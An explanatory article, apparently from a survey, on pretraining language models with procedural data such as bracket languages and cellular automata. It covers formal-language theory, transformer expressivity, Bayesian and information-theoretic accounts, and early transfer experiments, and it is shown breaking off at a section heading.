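# Pretraining language models on formal languages and procedural data

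## What procedural data are and how models are trained on them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In pretraining, the model normally starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and trains on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In recent years some researchers have added a shorter phase before this one, in which the model trains on sequences that a small program generates, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists or the successive states of a cellular automaton. These sequences contain no words and no facts about the world, yet several groups report that a model that starts this way needs less text afterwards.

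Researchers disagree about how far procedural data reduces the training a model needs. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, brought a model with one billion weights to its usual quality of prediction with 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that ordinary text, given the same amount of computation, did at least as well at predicting text in every setting they tried. Procedural data might also make a model's behaviour easier to predict, or to prove things about, because anyone can read the program that generates the data and work out what it can produce and how often, which nobody can do for a crawl of the web.

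### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A tokenizer cuts the training sequence into tokens. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token which actually comes next. A probability of 1 costs nothing; a probability of 1/27 costs about 3.30 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average over all T tokens:

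L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, exp(L), and lower values of both are better. A model with a perplexity of 27 does as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over 27 candidates at every step.

The same improvement can look very different as a percentage of loss and as a percentage of perplexity. For example, if the loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28 nats, it drops by 0.6%, while perplexity drops by 2%, from 27.1 to 26.6. Stern and colleagues make this conversion for the billion-weight model of Hu and colleagues, whose final loss fell by about 0.6% and perplexity by about 2%. A fall of 0.02 nats always lowers perplexity by about 2%, but the percentage change in loss depends on the starting value. Comparing percentages across papers therefore requires checking which quantity they refer to. Some papers use base-2 logarithms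 and report the loss in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats. Stern and colleagues report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text and so does not depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this with an invented word in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* If someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", the word might mean "triangle" or "blue object". An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data.

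The same researchers studied a version of this puzzle in English grammar by training small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules give this result: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training data fit both rules. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the main-verb rule produces a question beginning with "do" and the first-auxiliary rule produces one beginning with "don't".

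The networks' behaviour on such sentences depended on their design and on the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their examples. Networks of one design that differed only in seed began the question with the main verb's auxiliary in 17% to 90% of cases. The starting weights are thus one plausible source of bias. Pre-pretraining is an attempt to choose those weights deliberately without changing the network's design.

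### Data from a program and text from another model

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "procedural data" for the output of explicit algorithms and contrasts it with synthetic data, which typically comes from a trained model. Many other papers call bracket strings "synthetic" too, so the word alone does not show which kind of data a study used.

Procedural data come from a source whose rules can be stated in full. Hu and colleagues, for example, print their entire bracket generator, which fits on a page. It keeps a count of the open brackets of each type, with 64 types in the main experiments. When no brackets are open, it opens one at random. When 16 are open, it closes one. Otherwise it opens or closes one with equal probability. To close a bracket, it picks at random among the types that have one open. It stops after 2,048 symbols, even if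 some brackets are still open. These rules are enough to calculate the exact probability of each possible next symbol, given the symbols before it.

Nobody can list in advance the facts, habits and errors that will appear in stories a large language model generates to train a smaller one, because the large model was itself trained on text that no person has read in full. This is true even though the large model is also a program, and anyone who has its weights can compute its next-token probabilities.

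Two borderline cases recur in the literature. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use grids of cells that a small neural network with random weights updates step by step. These grids count as procedural data because the generator draws the network's weights and nothing in the grids comes from human writing. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) train some of their models on English text with each word replaced by its part-of-speech tag. These tag sequences are not procedural data, although they look just as abstract, because the algorithm only substitutes the tags and their order still comes from people.

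### Bracket languages and the Chomsky hierarchy

*Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* defines a formal language as any set of finite strings of symbols. Whether a string belongs to the set does not depend on its meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into nested classes by the kind of rules that generate them. Each class has a matching machine, as *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* explains, and the classes are easier to understand through the machines than through the rules.

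A finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can check any regular language. *One model for the learning of language* gives the example of strings of English adjectives, such as "adorable, friendly, young", which can continue indefinitely without a checker having to remember how many have gone by. Context-free languages need a stack, a memory of unlimited size in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. Context-sensitive languages may need a machine that can move back and forth over a workspace as long as the input. Every regular language is also context-free, and every context-free language is also context-sensitive (technicalities about the empty string aside).

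Most of the experiments use brackets. In k-Dyck, brackets of k types must nest, so each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still pair with one of the same type, with the opening bracket first, but pairs may cross. The table numbers the positions in each string from the left.

| String | In k-Dyck? | In k-Shuffle Dyck? | Which bracket closes which |
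|---|---|---|---|
| `( [ ] )` | yes | yes | 3 closes 2, 4 closes 1 |
| `( [ ) ]` | no | yes | 3 closes 1, 4 closes 2 |
| `( [ ( ] ) )` | no | yes | 4 closes 2; 5 and 6 close 1 and 3, in either order |
| `( ) ) (` | no | no | 3 has nothing to close |

The third string is a variant that Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, use to point out an ambiguity in k-Shuffle Dyck that cannot occur in k-Dyck. When the first closing parenthesis appears, two opening parentheses are still unmatched, and the rules of k-Shuffle Dyck do not specify which one it closes.

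k-Dyck is context-free for any number of bracket types, but k-Shuffle Dyck is context-free only with one type, when both languages are 1-Dyck. With two or more types, k-Shuffle Dyck is strictly context-sensitive. For example, a string can contain a run of opening parentheses, then a run of opening square brackets, then the closing parentheses, then the closing square brackets. If a machine with one stack reads this string, the square brackets are on top of the stack when the closing parentheses arrive, and the machine would have to discard them to reach the opening parentheses.

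The ranking is a poor guide to how hard these languages are to check in practice. A checker for k-Shuffle Dyck only has to keep one running count per bracket type and confirm that no count drops below zero and that all of them end at zero. A checker for k-Dyck must also track the order in which the brackets opened. For this reason, Hu and colleagues also classify languages by whether they can be defined in C-RASP, a restricted counting language. For any language definable in C-RASP, there is a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that can recognize it. k-Shuffle Dyck is definable in C-RASP, but k-Dyck with two or more bracket types is not.

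Their remaining test language is the copy language, ww, in which each string is some string w written twice, as in `1 2 3 1 2 3`. Position 4 repeats position 1, position 5 repeats position 2, and so on, so the dependencies all cross rather than nest. The language is context-sensitive and lies outside C-RASP.

These labels describe infinite languages, but a training corpus is finite. The bracket generator never has more than 16 brackets open at once, so a finite-state automaton could in principle track all of its output. With 64 bracket types, however, that automaton would need more than 10¹⁶ states, which makes counting a far simpler solution.

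### Pre-pretraining step by step

Papers call the method pre-pre-training, procedural pretraining or a warm-up phase. Whatever the name, it runs as follows.

1. **Generate the corpus.** The generator writes as many sequences as the run requires.

2. **Train briefly from random weights.** The task is next-token prediction, exactly as it will be on text. For exercises with a question and an answer, such as sorting a list, Jiang and colleagues compute the loss on the answer alone, since the question is random and offers nothing to learn. Hu and colleagues train for 500 steps, about 33 million tokens, ahead of some 665 million tokens of text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also train for 500 steps, but their steps are 32 times as large, so the phase covers about a billion tokens, ahead of 21 billion tokens of text. The share is about 5% in both. Jiang and colleagues get by with 0.1–0.3% in their larger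 runs.

3. **Carry the weights over.** Most of the network transfers as it stands. The two parts that depend on the vocabulary are the token embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the network's final state into probabilities. A language of 128 bracket symbols has no natural correspondence with a text vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so Stern and colleagues and Fittschen and colleagues discard both parts and draw new random values for them. Any benefit must then come through the layers in between. Hu and colleagues transfer all the weights directly. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes a further arrangement, in which the exercise, a simulated stack memory, uses the model's own text vocabulary from the start. The embeddings and the head then carry over without any resizing.

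4. **Reset the optimizer.** The optimizer is the algorithm that changes the weights. It keeps running averages of earlier adjustments and follows a schedule for the size of its steps. Both start afresh, so that the weights alone link the two phases.

5. **Train on text.** From here on, the run is ordinary pretraining. The baseline consists of this step alone, from random weights.

Small choices in this procedure can affect the result. For example, Hu and colleagues increase the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps of each phase, but their best phase of training on brackets lasts only 500 steps, so it ends before the learning rate peaks.

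The choice of control matters more. A model with an additional phase has had more training, whatever the data were, so careful studies include a run whose first phase uses a separate portion of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues also tried random strings, which left the model worse off than having no first phase. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer halfway through a run on text raised its final loss. A text control with the same reset is therefore weaker than it need be, which makes procedural data look better by comparison, so they trained their text control on a single schedule without the reset.

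### Additive and compute-matched comparisons

A model trained on procedural data can be compared with a baseline in two ways. In an additive comparison, both models train on the same amount of text, but the tested model also trains on procedural data and so gets more computation. In a compute-matched comparison, both models get the same total computation, so the procedural data replace some of the tested model's text.

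Whether pre-pretraining beats ordinary training can depend on how the two are compared. Suppose a procedural phase takes as much compute as 5 units of text and improves the model as much as 3 more units of text would. An additive comparison sets the procedural phase plus 100 units of text against 100 units of text alone, and pre-pretraining wins by the equivalent of 3 units. A compute-matched comparison reduces the text after the procedural phase to 95 units, and pre-pretraining loses by the equivalent of 2.

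Hu and colleagues measure this trade by the marginal rate of substitution, the number of text steps that each procedural step saves. In their illustrative example, the baseline needs 10,000 steps of text to reach a certain loss, while a model first trained for 500 steps on brackets needs 6,000, so each bracket step saves eight steps of text. If both kinds of step take the same compute, a rate above 1 favours pre-pretraining in either comparison, and a rate between 0 and 1 favours it only in the additive one. A negative rate means that the procedural phase did harm. Jiang and colleagues study the same trade in what they call the substitutive setting, where they hold final performance fixed, add a few procedural tokens, and measure how much text they can remove.

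Stern and colleagues ran both comparisons with brackets and with neural cellular automata, and the two gave opposite results. Adding a procedural phase to training on 50 or 100 million tokens of text lowered the loss. When they instead divided a fixed amount of computation between procedural data and a store of 100 million tokens of text, every division they tried raised the loss, even though the alternative was only more passes over the same text. The two experiments used models of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

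The right comparison depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a network can learn anything useful for English from brackets can accept an additive gain, provided that the text control does not show the same gain. Someone with a fixed compute budget needs the compute-matched result. A laboratory that has run out of text in a rare language but has spare compute is closer to the additive case, although it should still check how much another pass over the existing text would help.

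### Two tests: BLiMP and verbatim retrieval

Average loss does not show what a model has become better at, so researchers in this area often use two tests to find out.

BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests a language model's knowledge of English grammar. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so chance is 50%. The model needs no further training and doesn't have to answer questions. The pairs cover agreement, pronouns, quantifiers and nine other areas of grammar. A script writes them from templates, and the sentences are occasionally implausible, but both sentences in a pair are then equally so. In a sample of pairs, the majority vote of human raters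 matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual raters matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 (2019) scored 81.5%. The small models of Hu and colleagues score about 71%, with differences of a point or less between methods. Most BLiMP results on pre-pretraining are best read against these figures.

Verbatim retrieval measures whether a model can use information from further back in a text. Armeni, Honey and Linzen introduced the test in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022). Each item is a very short story that contains the same list of nouns twice. In one story, John writes down "nothing, riches, paper" before a meeting, takes a coffee break, and reads the list again. English usage gives no reason to expect "riches" after "nothing", so a model that assigns it a high probability the second time must have drawn on the first list. BLiMP items,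 by contrast, depend on evidence within a single sentence, as Yamaguchi and colleagues stress, so a training method may well raise one score without changing the other.

Papers score retrieval in different ways. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, divide the loss on each noun at its second appearance by the loss at its first, and subtract the result from one. If the loss on "riches" is 12 bits the first time and 0.6 bits the second, the score is 95%. As a check, they put unrelated nouns into the second list, and the score stayed below 10%. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead report the average loss over the entire story, including the meeting and the coffee break as well as the nouns. This average is between about 3.1 and 3.7 for their baselines. A fall of a few hundredths could come from better copying or from slightly better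 prediction of the prose around the lists.

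## Theory: why generated sequences could help with language

Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for why training on brackets, which contain no English, could help a model with English. The first is that the generator gives the model expectations about what data look like. The second is that generated sequences can serve as exercises that teach the model useful algorithms, chosen from those a transformer can run. The third concerns information, and addresses how a program of a few lines can contain anything for a network with a billion weights to learn.

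### The generator as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the possible explanations of some data, fixed before the data arrive. Bayes' rule then reweights the explanations by how well each one predicted the data, and the next prediction is the weighted average of their predictions. This calculation is usually too long to do exactly. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) showed that a network trained in the ordinary way can approximate it. They draw an explanation from the prior, such as a random curve, and sample data points from it. They show the network only these points, with one value hidden, and adjust it to give the hidden value a higher probability. They then repeat this with a new curve.

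The proof is short. Let D be the visible points, x the location of the hidden one and y its value. Averaged over everything the generator can produce, the loss is

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))] + constant

Here q is the network's prediction and p is the exact Bayesian one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The constant does not depend on the network, so any reduction in this loss brings the network closer to the Bayesian answer. If some setting of the weights reproduces p exactly, the weights with the lowest loss also reproduce it.

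Suppose, for example, that the generator picks a coin's bias (its chance of heads) for each sequence and then tosses the coin. The network receives only the tosses so far and predicts the next one. The table gives the exact Bayesian probability of heads under two such generators.

| Tosses so far | Bias uniform between 0 and 1 | Bias 0.1 or 0.9, equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one head | 0.67 | 0.82 |
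| two heads | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a uniform bias, the prediction after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule, which gives 2/3 after one head. With two possible biases, a head is nine times as likely to come from the 0.9 coin as from the 0.1 coin, so the weights on the two coins become 0.9 and 0.1, and the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The two predictions differ after the same head only because the learners were trained on different generators, which gave them different inductive biases. A bad prior can also keep a learner's predictions wrong, as the last row shows. The coin is probably close to fair, but the second learner's prior excludes such a coin, so its prediction stays at 0.90 however long the tosses continue in this proportion.

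The theorem concerns the best possible weights, which training has to find. According to Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, this requires a network expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor and training that converges fully. Trained transformers come close to the exact predictor on small statistical problems. In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap was below 0.01 after 12.8 million training prompts. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that its transformer's distance from the exact Bayes estimator was small compared with that estimator's own error.

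How much of this carries over to procedural data depends on the generator. Lee and colleagues give every cellular-automaton sequence its own random rule, so a model can only predict the next grid well by inferring the rule from the earlier grids, and they cite the Bayesian account for this reason. Training a model to infer hidden rules might well help it with text, where topic and style are hidden in a similar way. The bracket generator of Hu and colleagues has fixed settings, so there is no hidden rule to infer. For example, if two parentheses and one square bracket are open, each of the 64 opening symbols has probability 1/128, and the two possible closing symbols have probability 1/4 each. The Bayesian result holds here too, but it implies little more than that the model should learn to count the open brackets of each type.

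The bigger difficulty is that pre-pretraining is followed by training on other data. The equation above averages over the generator's output. Once training switches to text, the loss is averaged over text, and the weights that minimize it don't depend on where training started. A network that trains on uniform coins and then for long enough on coins with bias 0.1 or 0.9 should end up answering 0.82, with no remaining influence from its earlier answer of 2/3. In a similar experiment, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on uniform coins and then retrained all the weights on an equal mixture of two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The networks reached the exact Bayesian prediction for the mixture, but the retraining permanently altered the original predictor. Placing an optimized six-item prefix before the tosses, without changing the weights, did not produce the exact prediction.

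Müller and colleagues also tried a case their theorem doesn't cover. They wrote 55 lines of code that draw random straight lines as stand-ins for handwritten characters, trained a network on the drawings, and then continued training it on real characters from 30 alphabets. The result matched the best methods of the time. The approach can therefore work outside the theorem, but there the prior only provides a starting point for further training. Starting points matter while data and training steps are limited, which suggests that the benefit of pre-pretraining should shrink as the amount of text grows, unless the optimizer gets stuck somewhere that depends on where it began.

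Researchers disagree about whether a network's starting point counts as a prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, describe a network that learns new formal languages from a few examples and also learns some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network does. In their meta-learning procedure, a copy of the network trains on one formal language, and the original's weights then move in the direction that would have made the copy do better on unseen strings. This procedure directly searches for starting weights that let a network learn quickly, which pre-pretraining does not do.

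Well and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors…"* that even this method instils no prior, because the loss used in later training doesn't refer to one. McCoy and Griffiths' code stops after 6 to 15 passes over the examples of a new language. When the critics continued for 55 passes, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings. Bayesian learners normally resist such overfitting. The critics also trained the network on 1,000 strings of the language aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's, with n at most 16. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38 and failed on everything longer. The Bayesian learner it was meant to imitate had found the rule and gets every length right.

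Stopping training early favours solutions near the starting weights, so it could be seen as a kind of prior. Well and colleagues answer that the proofs behind this idea cover linear regression under special assumptions, and that there is no reason to expect the resulting preferences to match the original prior. A good starting point still seems to count as an inductive bias, since it makes the network prefer some generalizations to others. But it is weaker than a prior, because it can fade with further training and its preferences can't be determined by inspecting the generator.

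Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose instead that the network acquires reusable parts, such as counters, that are hard to learn from random weights. On this view, the designer of a generator should choose a language for the mechanisms it requires, not for its simplicity. For example, the language ab, abab, ababab is simpler than ab, aabb, aaabbb, but only the second requires a counter.

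### What a transformer can compute

If generated sequences help by teaching mechanisms that carry over to language, it matters which mechanisms a transformer can build. Theorists study this by comparing transformers with logics, whose limits are easier to prove.

FO(M), first-order logic with majority, gives an upper bound on the languages that certain idealized transformers can recognize. Its formulas describe positions in a string using phrases such as "for every position i", "there is a position j", and "for most positions i". "Most" can also be used to express exact counts, such as "the string contains exactly three a's". In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) considered transformers in which the number of digits the network can use grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that every such transformer can be translated into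 an FO(M) formula, so none of them can recognize a language that FO(M) cannot define. The majority quantifier is necessary because plain first-order logic captures transformers with hard attention but is too weak for soft attention, the standard kind, which spreads its weight over many positions (*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, 2025).

C-RASP gives a lower bound on what transformers can compute. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) define it as a small programming language in which each line assigns a truth value or a count to every position. A line may count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract or compare counts, or combine truth values. They proved that every such program compiles into a soft-attention transformer that works on inputs of any length. In their construction, an attention head averages a yes-or-no condition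 by spreading its weight evenly over the i positions so far and a start marker, which gives the count divided by i + 1. All counts at a position share this denominator, so later layers can compare the fractions instead of the counts.

A program for 1-Dyck needs only the current depth:

depth(i) = (number of "(" up to i) − (number of ")" up to i)

It accepts a string of length n if depth(n) = 0 and the depth never falls below zero. The string `( ) ) (` meets the first condition but is rejected because its depth drops to −1 at the third symbol.

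| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string ends at depth zero, but the program recorded a violation at position 3 and so rejects it. k-Shuffle Dyck needs only one copy of the program for each bracket type.

That does not work for k-Dyck with two or more types. Both copies accept `( [ ) ]`, although its brackets cross. To reject it, a program must match each closing bracket to its opening bracket and compare their types. FO(M) can do this because its formulas can refer to two positions at once, while conditions in C-RASP refer to a single position. For example, an FO(M) formula can express that the bracket at i closes the one at j if i is the first position after j where the depth is lower than at j.

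Hu and colleagues prove that every C-RASP program for k-Dyck fails, not just the obvious one. In their argument, Alice holds the first part of a string and Bob holds the rest. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then decide whether the whole string belongs to the language. An earlier theorem guarantees that for any language in C-RASP, the message only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, since Alice essentially just reports some counts. Suppose Alice holds 1,000 opening brackets. In 1-Dyck, she sends the number 1,000, which takes 10 bits. In k-Shuffle Dyck with 64 types, she sends 64 counts, which take at most 640 bits. In k-Dyck with 64 types, each sequence of opening brackets needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so Bob needs to know all of hers, which takes 6 bits per bracket, or 6,000 bits. Doubling the string doubles the 6,000 bits but adds only one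 bit to each count. The copy language ww is also outside C-RASP, because Bob cannot check the second half without knowing the whole first half.

Building on this, Hu and colleagues hypothesize that a useful language for pre-pretraining should be hierarchical, because sentences are, and definable in C-RASP, because other work suggests that transformers generalize to longer strings when they learn such languages. They classify their four languages as follows, with k at least 2.

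| | Context-free | Strictly context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Definable in C-RASP | 1-Dyck | k-Shuffle Dyck |
| Definable in FO(M), not in C-RASP | k-Dyck | ww |

They count all three bracket languages as hierarchical. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the languages in the top row will work better than those in the bottom row, but their own experiments only partly support this. It does not predict whether 1-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck will work better, though the crossing brackets in k-Shuffle Dyck resemble the crossing dependencies in some Swiss German sentences.

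There are reasons to be cautious about the hypothesis even before the experiments. A language's position in the Chomsky hierarchy does not determine whether it is hierarchical. For example, ww is context-sensitive but has no hierarchy, so half of the hypothesis is a matter of judgement. Training on k-Shuffle Dyck also does not require a model to learn about nesting, because a model with 64 running counts can predict the generator's output perfectly without representing which bracket sits inside which.

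Like the Chomsky classes, the theorems concern strings of unlimited length and depth. The bracket generator allows at most 16 open brackets, so Alice's message for k-Dyck would need at most about 96 bits, and the proof that k-Dyck lies outside C-RASP does not cover that case. Even for unlimited strings, a language outside a lower bound is not necessarily beyond transformers, because it may fall in the gap between the two bounds.

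The lower bound assumes very exact arithmetic. To tell 500 opening brackets from 501 in a string of 1,000, the idealized network has to distinguish 500/1001 from 501/1001, and the difference shrinks as strings get longer. Real networks store numbers with a fixed number of digits. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), fixed-precision transformers are equivalent to a smaller fragment of C-RASP that allows only positive multiples of counts. That fragment defines only regular languages, so it can't define 1-Dyck at unlimited depth. C-RASP is best taken as a guide to what transformers learn easily, and experiments are needed to test whether it is a good one.

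### What a short program can teach

Both arguments so far depend on the sequences containing something worth learning. Classical information theory makes this look doubtful. By the data processing inequality, no processing of data X, deterministic or random, can increase the information the data carry about their source. A similar rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Applying a function to a string increases its complexity by at most the length of the function's own program, plus a constant. A billion brackets generated by a one-page program therefore contain no more information than the program and its random seed.

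Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept these theorems but note that they assume an observer with unlimited computation. Such an observer gains nothing from seeing the consequences of a program it already has, but an observer with limited computation can gain a great deal. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings and strategy.

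To measure what a limited learner can extract, they look for the shortest two-part description of the data X. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to the data and runs within a time limit T. The second part is the data, encoded with the help of those probabilities:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S(X) = |P*|, H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. S is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that is worth writing down. H is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random afterwards. Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 6,000 bits of surprise and a 3,000-bit program leaves 3,500. The longer program wins, 6,500 bits to 7,000, so if no other program does better, the epiplexity is 3,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy 3,500.

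Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every outcome equal probability already predicts them as well as possible. The output of a cryptographic random number generator also has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for any learner that runs in polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues prove that when such a generator stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, the time-bounded entropy rises from about k to about n while the epiplexity stays nearly constant, so the deterministic computation creates information, but almost none that the learner can use.

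An experiment with cellular automata also produced the useful kind. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify any rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from a random first row. Under rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, the loss fell quickly and then stayed flat, and both measures were low. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss did not fall. Under rule 54, it fell slowly and kept falling as compute grew, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are equally long and take equally long to run, so a designer cannot use program length or running time to predict how much a model can learn from a generator.

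Although the rule has only eight bits, Finzi and colleagues argue that a model without enough compute to simulate 48 steps has to learn extra structure in the form of shortcuts. It can learn which patterns travel along the row, how fast they move, and what happens when they collide. A catalogue of such patterns is longer than the rule but faster to use. To support this explanation, they trained another version of the model that could work through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of compute, this version suddenly outperformed the original, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, presumably because the model had found the short rule and no longer needed the catalogue.

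Hidden information can also require a model to learn computations that the generator never performs. A program that picks a coin's bias and tosses the coin never calculates (h + 1)/(n + 2), but someone predicting the next toss after h heads in n tosses needs that formula. Finzi and colleagues tested a larger version of this with random sequences over eight symbols, generated from a table of the probabilities that each symbol follows another. When they showed the model part of the table and hid the rest, it learned to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when they showed the whole table or none of it. Lee and colleagues create the same situation by giving each cellular-automaton sequence its own rule.

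One can estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run as the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for trivial data or pure noise, and large for data on which the model keeps improving. The estimate is rough, typically several times larger than the one from a more careful method, but the two methods mostly rank data sets alike. Compressibility is a poor substitute for epiplexity because pure noise would score as the least compressible. Lee and colleagues cite epiplexity to explain why models can learn from simple rules, but they select their automata by how poorly gzip compresses their output.

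Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because it measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for the next task. Their experiments suggest a link. When they trained models on chess games with the final board before the moves, epiplexity was higher than with the moves first, and the models were clearly better at judging positions, though no better at chess puzzles. Their proofs give less support. They show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is a very modest amount of structure.

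The theory also does not favour procedural data over text. When Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small images at equal compute, text had the highest epiplexity. They did not measure bracket languages, but the argument seems to count against 1-Dyck, even though 1-Dyck satisfies the expressivity hypothesis. Once a model has learned to keep one count, it has nothing more to learn from 1-Dyck, so its loss should level off early. A cellular automaton of moderate complexity should be better training data.

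Whether data are moderately difficult depends on the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a range between data that are too simple for the current model and data that are too hard for it, and this range shifts as the model improves. A generator with fixed settings will eventually produce data outside it. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) therefore trains the generator too, rewarding it when a batch of its data lowers the learner's loss on a running sample of everything generated so far. But that generator is a neural network, so its output is no longer procedural data with rules that someone can write down.

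## Early transfer experiments, 2020 to 2023

The first experiments predate most of this theory. Researchers mainly wanted to know what kinds of structure help a learner with language, and reducing the amount of training text needed was at most a side benefit, so their designs differ from current pre-pretraining. Some froze most of the network after the first phase, and others skipped general text and went straight to training on a task such as summarization.

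### Music, code and brackets with frozen weights

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update a running memory. They trained each network on a single data source until it stopped improving, then froze the LSTM's weights and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish.

The sources included classical piano performances, Java code without comments, Wikipedia in twelve languages, and two artificial languages of paired integers. In both, the same integer opens and closes a pair. The nested generator either opens a new pair or closes the most recent one still open. The other generator draws an integer and a distance, then writes the integer at two positions that far apart, so pairs may cross, much as in k-Shuffle Dyck. The distances come from linked words in parsed Spanish sentences. Music and Java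 come from people, so only the integer languages and the random word lists are procedural data.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally frequent | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Crossing pairs | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Another human language | 61 (Portuguese) to 118 (Korean, Turkish) |
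| Spanish | 52 |

With the LSTM frozen, the embeddings can still learn from Spanish that a word is common or that it is a noun, but the way the network combines a word with earlier ones must come from the first phase. If the whole network had trained on Spanish, it could have learned how to relate words from Spanish itself, regardless of the first phase. Any remaining advantage might then only mean that its starting weights were easier to train. However, a frozen test does not measure how much the first phase would help when every weight is trained, because the network might soon learn the same thing from text.

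The nested and crossing pairs gave the same result, so the LSTMs did not need nesting to benefit. Word frequencies alone accounted for only about 20 points of perplexity. The crossing-pair corpus has the same word frequencies as the second random corpus and differs only in that each integer appears twice, yet it lowered perplexity by 323 points.

But that figure overstates what networks learned from the pairs. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, added a control that the first study lacked, a frozen network with untrained random weights. Networks trained on random words tended to do worse than this control, especially LSTMs. When words are independent, earlier words don't help with prediction, so a network learns to discard them. Ri and Tsuruoka confirmed this by training simple classifiers to recover earlier tokens from a network's output. The classifiers did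 worse on networks trained on random words than on untrained networks. The comparison between nested and crossing pairs doesn't depend on the random-word baseline.

The reason pretraining on music helps with Spanish is still open to interpretation. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), a later study of transformers, attributes the transfer to attention weights that track hierarchy and long-range dependencies, and compares the return of a musical theme to a verb agreeing with its subject. The crossing pairs make the role of long-range dependencies plausible, since they contain little else.

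### From brackets straight to English tasks

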